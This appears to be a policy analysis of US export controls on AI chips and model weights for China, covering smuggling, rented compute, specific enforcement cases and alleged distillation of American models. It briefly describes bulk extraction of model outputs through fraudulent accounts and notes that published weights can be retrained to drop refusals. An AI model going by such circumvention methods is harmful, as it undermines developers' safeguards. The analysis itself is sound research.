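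The UN General Assembly passed two AI resolutions by consensus in 2024. The United States sponsored one, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China sponsored the other, on helping countries build their AI abilities, with US support. China's resolution also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", but neither resolution is binding, and governments can interpret "non-discriminatory" as they like. In 2021, when China proposed a resolution directly criticizing export restrictions on technology for peaceful uses, 78 countries voted for it, 55 voted against, and 43 abstained. The consensus on access therefore does not include a right to buy controlled goods.

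The charge of discrimination is strongest for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where the November rule favours American-owned data centres over local ones. It is weaker for most of Africa and Latin America. Being in Kenya does not by itself mean that a company needs a licence, and a lack of money and reliable electricity is usually a much bigger obstacle than American law. Ending the controls would mainly help countries that can already afford the chips.

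China also restricts technology when that suits its interests. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that it would require licences for foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths by value. The rule had a similar reach to the American foreign direct product rule. A month later, after a deal with Trump, Beijing suspended it for a year.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

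Sellers and many critics of the controls claim that denying chips to China makes it build its own sooner. Market shares seem to support this. Huang said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia supplied about 55% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, and Chinese makers about 41%, or 1.65 million cards. Huawei supplied roughly half of the Chinese-made cards.

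Nvidia's share fell for at least two reasons. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It reversed course in July, but Chinese officials then told companies to avoid the chip. Market share cannot show how much Chinese makers gained from each government's restrictions. Their share can also rise when foreign supply shrinks, even if they produce no more chips than before.

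Production is a better measure, but the evidence on it is mixed. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, about a quarter of what IDC later counted as shipped. IDC's count includes older and weaker models, but stockpiles probably explain part of the gap. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the chip's computing, for companies secretly acting for Huawei. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. Huawei had also stockpiled South Korean memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. If Kessler's estimate was roughly right, much of the apparent substitution in 2025 came from Chinese products built with foreign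 parts.

Chinese companies' purchases suggest that they still lack enough good domestic chips. CNA reports that Chinese alternatives have yet to match Nvidia's H200, and that by the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 on the unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no licence, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

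Export controls on chips such as Nvidia's H200 send Chinese buyers to Huawei and give it a reason to expand. But Chinese factories have trouble filling those orders because other controls keep them from buying extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. While production is the bottleneck, extra orders raise prices more than output, though the profits can pay for new factories later. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. He favours the controls, and the 2027 figure is a forecast, but even an estimate several times higher would leave Huawei with few chips to export. For now, this weakens the concern that Huawei will soon take Nvidia's customers abroad.

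Two House committee chairmen similarly said after a classified briefing in April 2026 that the controls on chips and machines had strengthened the American lead (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind that statement.

Defenders of the controls also reply that China wanted independence in chips long before 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for the industry alongside its 2014 chip policy. A roadmap attached to *Made in China 2025*, the 2015 industrial policy, set a target for Chinese companies to meet 70% of domestic chip demand by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put it on the Entity List. American controls therefore did not create the policy, but they may still have sped it up, since Chinese companies kept buying mostly from Nvidia until they could no longer rely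 on it.

The H200 decision is the closest thing to an experiment, because Washington lifted part of its restriction and Beijing imposed its own. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already saying in January 2026 that China was "rejecting" the chip. Nvidia's supporters can argue that Beijing learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers, while their opponents can argue that it would have protected its industry anyway. Either way, selling more chips to China now is unlikely to stop it from replacing American chips, and would give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime.

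## How much computing power gets through the gaps

Refusing to sell chips to China achieves little if Chinese developers can get the same computing power some other way. Leakage is the share of a restricted supply that still reaches the restricted user, legally or illegally. Nobody knows how large it is for AI chips. Even a high figure wouldn't settle what the policy should be, because some people would see it as a reason to close more gaps and others as a reason to abandon the restrictions.

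Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the speed of one Nvidia H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so a B200 counts as more than two H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory, so it undervalues chips like the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but good at running trained models.

### Four routes

Smuggling usually means resale through a third country. A company outside China buys chips, claiming they are for its own use, and sells them to a Chinese buyer. This is illegal under American law without a licence. Selling the chips inside China is not an offence, so smugglers mainly have to deceive people outside it, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Gregory Allen told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry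 sources described big operations by early 2024. The timing makes sense because Nvidia could lawfully sell China the A800 and H800, which were only slightly worse than the restricted chips, until October 2023.

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad and use them there. The headquarters test has required a licence for such purchases since November 2023, but American officials disagree about whether the requirement lapsed for a time.

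Sometimes the subsidiary sells the servers, as with Aivres, a Californian server maker. It belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, but the list does not name Aivres. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers ultimately used the servers. The exports were probably legal for most of that time, because the Entity List normally covered only the companies it named. In autumn 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half-owned by a listed one, but six weeks later suspended the change for a year under a truce with China.

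Companies that design their own chips can use the foundry route. Since 2020 Huawei has needed a US licence to have TSMC make advanced chips for it, so other companies secretly placed orders on its behalf. This was illegal, whether or not TSMC knew. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the die, though Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. The Biden administration responded with the foundry licensing rules, but Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department had not been enforcing them until it revived them in November 2026.

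Lawyers generally considered renting computing power abroad legal until November 2026, when BIS claimed that its 2023 control had already covered some of it. Renting doesn't require a constant connection to China. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home. Malaysia said it was checking the report.

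Nvidia reportedly told data-centre customers to limit Chinese companies to 49% of their capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. BIS now says its old control applied at 50%, so Nvidia may have seen the legal risk before BIS announced that interpretation.

One chip can take several of these routes. A subsidiary in Malaysia may buy it, let its parent use it over a network, and later ship it to China. Anyone who adds up the computing power from each route has to avoid counting that chip more than once.

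### The dispute over subsidiaries

On Sunday 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance confirming that the headquarters test still applied to sales of AI chips to subsidiaries abroad.

According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the doubt arose because the 2025 framework had moved the licence requirement for some chips from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, compliance staff at distributors and server makers wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

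By 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" was circulating in Washington. It alleged that nothing now restricted Chinese companies' access to the best American chips. BIS replied with the guidance, maintaining that the headquarters test had applied continuously since November 2023. Bloomberg then reported that officials privately disagreed about whether there had been a gap and whether companies had used it to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times puts the possible gap at 18 months, but only about 12 months passed between the two BIS announcements.

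BIS has a stronger legal case here than in its dispute over renting. The headquarters test was in the published rules, and BIS had not advised companies that they could ignore it. But it had announced that it would not enforce the framework that now contained part of the requirement. A company that stopped applying for licences took a risk, but a court might hesitate to punish it for relying on that announcement.

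Whether there was a gap also determines whether subsidiaries bought the chips legally or the sales were violations that BIS failed to stop. Nobody has published an estimate of how many chips they bought.

### The estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips smugglers took into China in 2024. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. They calculated a total of around 100,000 H100s from the stock that some sellers reported, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. They combined these data with press reports in a simulation.

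In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the CNAS figure to 2025 and added an estimate of rented computing power. For the rental estimate, it listed the foreign data centres known to serve Chinese companies, gave each a range of sizes, and scaled up the total to account for any not yet identified.

Customs records provide a check that does not depend on what smugglers tell journalists. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese trade data on Malaysia's purchases of GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia makes.

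| Author and date | Quantity | Method | Estimate (90% range, if given) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Number of sellers times sales per seller | 140,000 chips (about 20,000 to 800,000) | Few reliable figures on sales |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Compute smuggled by the end of 2025 | CNAS figure plus a simulation for 2025 | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Shares the CNAS guesses |
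| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Compute smuggled by the end of 2025 | Known cases scaled up, blended with a market estimate | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Unknown detection rate |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Compute rented abroad | Known clusters times an allowance for unknown ones | 1.03 million H100e (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Cloud companies do not disclose customers |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Servers smuggled from Malaysia to China, 2024–25 | Chinese import records compared with Malaysian export records | More than $3 billion | Records can differ for innocent reasons |
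| TrendForce, May 2025 | Malaysian GPU imports | Taiwanese trade data | $6.45 billion in January–April 2025, $4.88 billion in all of 2024 | No separation of local use, renting and resale |
| C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks | Restricted chips shipped through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023–25 | Count of trade records | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Misses anything the records do not name |

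The three smuggling totals don't independently confirm one another, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch used the CNAS method for part of its own estimate. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller sells, all three totals are wrong in the same direction.

The customs gap is more useful as a check. The $2.5 billion of hardware in the largest American prosecution corresponds to about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the unexplained $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, which fits the lower part of Epoch's range. But not every server contains AI chips. Customs offices also tend to record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next, so a Malaysian-made server that travels through Singapore can appear in one country's figures but not the other's.

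Epoch's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's AI compute but about a third of the compute inside China. It is also less than the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for sale to China in six months, although few of those chips arrived at first.

ChinaTalk's claim that renting supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute seems to come from the same study, in which renting accounts for 1.03 million of 2.8 million H100e, or 37%. If the other sources of compute stay at their central values, the range for renting gives a share between 25% and 50%. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total. This partly supports the 2.8 million figure but doesn't confirm how much came by each route.

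ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large-scale training, because data takes time to travel long distances. This delay would not obviously stop them, since the chips in a cluster mostly exchange data with one another and the developer can deliver the training data in advance. A more serious obstacle is that the rented chips are spread over many sites, which a developer cannot easily join into one cluster.

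None of the smuggling estimates includes chips from the foundry route. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910C chips as homegrown. The 910B has one computing die and the 910C has two, so together they contain about 1.9 million dies, slightly fewer than TSMC reportedly made for companies acting for Huawei. The two totals may not count the same dies, because some of Huawei's came from SMIC, a Chinese foundry, and some TSMC dies failed or stayed in storage. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, concludes that Huawei would have produced far fewer chips in 2024 and 2025 without its stock from TSMC. The Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count provide about 700,000 H100e. If most of them contain TSMC dies, the foundry route supplied about as much compute as Epoch's central estimate for smuggling.

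There is much less evidence about where Chinese companies trained particular models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that a former OpenAI researcher found nearly every leading Chinese model was trained on "frontier compute". That term describes the type of chip, not where it was or how the developer got it. DeepSeek, for instance, may have legally bought the H800s for its V3 model.

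Fedasiuk also points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. This is weak evidence of diversion. Nvidia said in its annual report for the year to January 2025 that many customers use Singapore for invoicing, and that less than 2% of its sales by value were shipped there.

### How Epoch AI gets from known cases to a total

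Every chip smuggled into China has to be diverted from legal trade and reach a buyer there. Epoch therefore separately estimates how many chips are diverted outside China and how many are resold inside it. The two estimates should roughly agree.

For diversion, it lists 12 cases from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists discover:

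smuggled total = compute in known cases that reached China ÷ detection rate

If 165,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total that got through is 660,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 275,000 at 60%, and 1.65 million at 10%. Epoch's calculation is more elaborate, but uncertainty about the detection rate alone produces a range about as wide as the published one.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips. Epoch's central estimate of 25% draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. Detection may be easier for chips than for drugs, because investigators who catch a chip smuggler once often find invoices for all his earlier sales.

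Epoch estimates resale by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips, which gives a total of anywhere from under 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, since sellers won't all be tiny or all be huge, but the wide range shows how uncertain an estimate based on press reports is. Epoch also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom a reporter could find.

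Epoch runs each calculation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The central estimate is 530,000 H100e from the diversion calculation and 700,000 from the resale calculation. Epoch then averages the random draws from the two, with more weight on diversion, and gets 660,000.

The blended range is narrower than either original, and Epoch acknowledges that averaging causes some of the narrowing. The two original estimates also rely on some of the same cases and news reports, so they can share errors. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the published range suggests.

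### The Supermicro indictment

Two cases account for nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversions. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China.

In the court papers, prosecutors argue that the buyer, which they call "Company-1", did not have room to store or use so many servers, and that brokers working with the defendants sent most of them to China. But they give a dollar figure only for the servers that arrived there in April and May 2025, which they value at $510 million. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China.

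No court has tested the allegations yet, but ChinaTalk raised its central estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 because of the indictment. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the public heard of the case, so officials may know of other cases that outside researchers cannot count.

The evidence is firmer in a smaller case, the prosecution of Hao Global, another company on Epoch's list. A plea deal in that case covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China, less than 1% of the compute on the list.

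Prosecutions have become more common. dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* cites a count by the Justice and Commerce departments of 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. But the number of charges is a poor guide to the amount of smuggling because it also rises when the government investigates more.

### Megaspeed

The other large case on Epoch's list is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed on 16 November 2026 that they were investigating it. Commerce had begun its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over. The departments promised to pursue "any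 criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges.

Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Smuggling could explain the difference of roughly 50,000, but so could storage, lawful resale or an incomplete inventory. Epoch allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China, in which case its list of known diversions would shrink by almost 40%.

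Megaspeed's origins add to the suspicion. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces it to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, created in 2023. The New York Times later alleged that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

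US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. The Jakarta Post's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) notes that Beijing denies this and that Reuters could not verify it. She could be innocent of spying even if smugglers took the missing chips.

Singapore is also investigating. According to Eurasia Review, it found too little evidence to conclude that she had committed an offence, but said she had given inaccurate information and understated her role. Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* cites a Wall Street Journal report that an associate, Li Ming, helped run Megaspeed. Singapore has charged him with lying to Supermicro about who would receive its servers, but the charges do not mention Megaspeed.

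The type of charge matters for cooperation between Singapore and the United States. According to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026), citing the BBC, Singapore does not forbid companies to pass advanced AI chips to foreign firms. Its prosecutors therefore have to prove a false statement or some other breach of local law, while for American prosecutors the unlicensed transfer may be enough.

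### Kimi K3 and the servers in Thailand

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models in the company's own tests. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips. He wrote in a post that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House*).

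Kratsios didn't say that Moonshot trained K3 on the Thai servers. By November, Fedasiuk was telling Hindustan Times that it had, citing the White House. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) reports that Kratsios published no evidence. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations baseless, according to MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี*.

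Other reporting supports the claim about the chips more than the claim about Thailand. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* cites The Information as reporting that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Moonshot reportedly combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single one had enough. Those providers may have used data centres in China, abroad or both.

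Whether anyone broke the law depends on where the chips were and whether Moonshot rented or bought them. If Moonshot rented them from a Thai company, most lawyers would have considered that legal at the time, unless Moonshot used more than half of the data centre. If it bought the servers through a subsidiary, the headquarters test required a licence. If the servers were in China, somebody probably smuggled them.

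Bloomberg later saw documents describing a deal from August 2026, in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with Blackwell chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for $64.8 million (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350% more than the going rate in the United States. The owner had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business with the owner. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export licence.

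The deal came after K3's release, so Moonshot could not have used these servers to train that model. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would also cover only 256 chips. But if the price is accurate, the controls made this computing power several times more expensive but still obtainable.

### Where demand may move after November 2026

Since 19 November, an operator abroad has needed a licence to rent a Chinese company more than the equivalent of 757 H100s. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected operators to replace, in portions of that size, the million rented H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's figures. They can split some work this way, especially running finished models, but they can't split the training of large models.

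Moonshot was reportedly already in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly to run its models, though it also asked about training. If the chips were B200s, a cluster of 8,000 would be about 24 times the limit. The new rule applies in Europe too, so an honest seller would now have to apply for a licence. A Chinese developer could still try to rent through a European company that hides the developer's involvement, but an unknown start-up would find it hard to explain why it needs 8,000 chips.

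The rule does not apply inside the United States. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 8,000 chips in Johor may be able to rent them in Virginia, because the chips there are neither exported nor transferred abroad. McGuire calls this a "huge loophole" and predicts that Northern Virginia, which has an enormous concentration of data centres, will become the centre of Chinese AI. He says the Commerce Department could close the gap immediately under its existing authority.

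That last point is doubtful. Fedasiuk says Commerce considered controlling remote computing in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers decided it lacked the authority. The November rule relies mostly on conditions attached to exported hardware, and those conditions cannot cover a chip that stays in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act might fill the gap, but it has passed only the House. The Biden administration also proposed in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but that rule had not taken effect by spring 2026.

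McGuire may also overstate how many companies would move. A Chinese developer renting computers in Virginia would keep its models and data on machines that American courts can order searched and American officials can have switched off. Chinese law limits which user data it may send abroad. American cloud companies are short of capacity and may refuse the business to avoid trouble with Congress. The American government can also watch rentals in the United States more easily than rentals in Malaysia. But renting in the United States would still give Chinese developers the computing power that the rule is meant to deny them, and American companies would take the business that Malaysian ones lost.

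Smuggling could grow as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips, because they will pay more for smuggled ones, and higher prices make longer and riskier routes worthwhile. The rule adds licence requirements for five countries, but C4ADS also traced shipments through India, which is not one of them. However, Epoch notes that investigators have disrupted several large operations, and new ones need time to find suppliers and customers.

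### What data would settle the question

Figures from cloud companies would help most in estimating how much computing power is rented. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves companies with headquarters in China, and none would say. Each could report one total a year to the government without publishing customers' names. Smaller operators in Asia matter as much, and BIS will learn about some of them from licence applications under the new rule. These figures would still leave out customers who hide their identity by renting through another company.

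The basic check for smuggling is to compare the chips a buyer received with those in its buildings, as with Megaspeed. Nvidia and the server makers know what they shipped, and location checks on the chips could eventually show where they are. At present, inspectors mostly visit companies they already suspect, so their visits provide little information about the others.

Random inspections would correct this. If BIS and its partners visited 200 randomly chosen sites and found chips missing at 10, the true share of sites with missing chips would probably be between about 3% and 9%. They would also have to count the missing chips, since one large site can matter more than a hundred small ones. The inspections would need permission from the host governments.

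Investigators could use serial numbers to measure the detection rate directly. If they recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips on sale in China and traced 250 of them to cases they already knew, the rate would be about 25%. The sample would have to include sellers whom the police had not already found, or the result would be too high. Epoch could then use data from the chip trade instead of a comparison with tax evasion.

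## Whether restrictions on models hold across borders

A trained model is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing, whereas a smuggled chip has a serial number and can only be in one place. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open language model so far, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. At half a byte each, the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice the theft.

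Hosted access to a model is easier to withdraw than a chip, but the customer keeps the answers it has already received and can use them to train another model.

### The control on closed weights

The United States once tried to license model weights much as it licenses chips. Its 2025 framework created classification 4E091 for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 2.6 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose this measure because more training generally makes a model of a given design more capable. It did not restrict smaller models because copies were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria but expected some would soon.

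BIS focused on weights because a rival can often find a model's design in published work or reconstruct it, but needs thousands of advanced chips to produce the weights. Whoever holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. BIS feared that a single diverted copy of a model could give a terrorist group permanent access to all its capabilities, so it generally presumed that licence applications should be denied. Companies headquartered in the United States or its 18 close partners could receive weights in most countries without a licence if they met security requirements.

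Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that had trained such a model on American-controlled chips. Under the control, the company would have needed an American licence even to pass the model to another Chinese company inside China. Washington would have had almost no way of detecting the transfer.

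BIS exempted published weights, partly because small companies and independent safety researchers benefit from them. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to divert it. A foreign developer could therefore have narrowed the American control by releasing an open model. If a Chinese developer had released one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have freely exported closed models trained with fewer operations. The rule also put no new limits on hosted access, because BIS wanted people abroad to benefit from the models without holding the weights.

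The November 2026 rule removed both 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights, according to Holland & Knight. Nobody ever had to comply with the control, so there is no evidence on whether it would have kept weights from spreading.

BIS can still act against a particular model without a listed control on weights. It did so in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend foreign access to two models, reportedly citing its controls on military-intelligence uses (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). The November rule also affects models indirectly by limiting the rental of computing power to companies that supply models to Chinese firms.

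Otherwise, access depends mostly on the developers' own terms. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that Anthropic and most other leading developers of closed models forbid customers to train models on the answers they receive. An American company would probably have trouble enforcing these terms against a developer in Hangzhou.

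### How one model learns from another

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. In distillation, the text is a stronger model's answer. If the stronger model, the "teacher", answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the developer adjusts the "student" to reduce

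loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, and the sum runs over the whole answer. The loss is small when the student would probably have written the same thing. A company that distils its own model can also use the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the teacher did not choose, so the student learns more from each answer. An outside customer usually sees only the text, so they need more of it.

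Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation is "not inherently nefarious". Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics often distil companies' models for research. The dispute is about companies whose competitors distil their models without permission.

### What American companies and agencies allege

The accusations began with DeepSeek. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. At the time, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the evidence. In February 2026, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek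 was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Anthropic has published the most figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later told lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. By September it was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July (93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station). The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals could count some exchanges twice.

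At the peak, about 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. No person types that many questions, so software was almost certainly sending them. But a legitimate business that builds Claude into its product can generate similar traffic, and only Anthropic has the records it might be able to use to distinguish the two.

The US government has made similar claims. An April memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by organisations based mainly in China, according to PC Gamer. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Three weeks later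 OpenAI also accused Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The agencies consider distillation central to how these companies develop models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The claim makes more sense for the last stages of training, when developers use a much smaller set of good examples to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. Distillation cannot be central by volume, because even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3.

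China's embassy in Washington called the April memo's claim "pure slander", and Beijing has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusation when Liu wrote in February. Critics accuse American developers of hypocrisy because they trained their models on other people's books and articles, often without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that the American developer Thinking Machines reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids this use of its models.

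### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable?

In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Users had already noticed K3 calling itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them.

This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but such text is common on the internet, and K3 could have picked up the name there. It is also weak evidence about Fable in particular. Because of the June order, Fable was on general sale for only a few days that month and about two weeks in July before K3 came out. That was enough time to collect answers for a last round of training, but hardly enough to base a whole model on them. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

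Outside researchers told the South China Morning Post that evidence for the accusation was lacking, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The US government may have better evidence that it has not published. From what is public, several Chinese developers seem likely to have trained on American models' answers, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much their models gained from it.

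Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because a developer needs advanced chips to distill on a large scale. A student model does still need chips for training and serving users. But if distillation saves as much time and money as Anthropic claims, a developer with few chips has more reason to use it, and each chip it can't get sets the developer back less.

Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about attempts to copy their models. That should make repeated extraction harder, but it cannot take back answers that a developer has already collected.

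### Why publication ends control

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't cut off people who misuse them by closing their accounts, and anyone with the file can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A government can later ban the model at home, but copies abroad will keep working. By July 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times.

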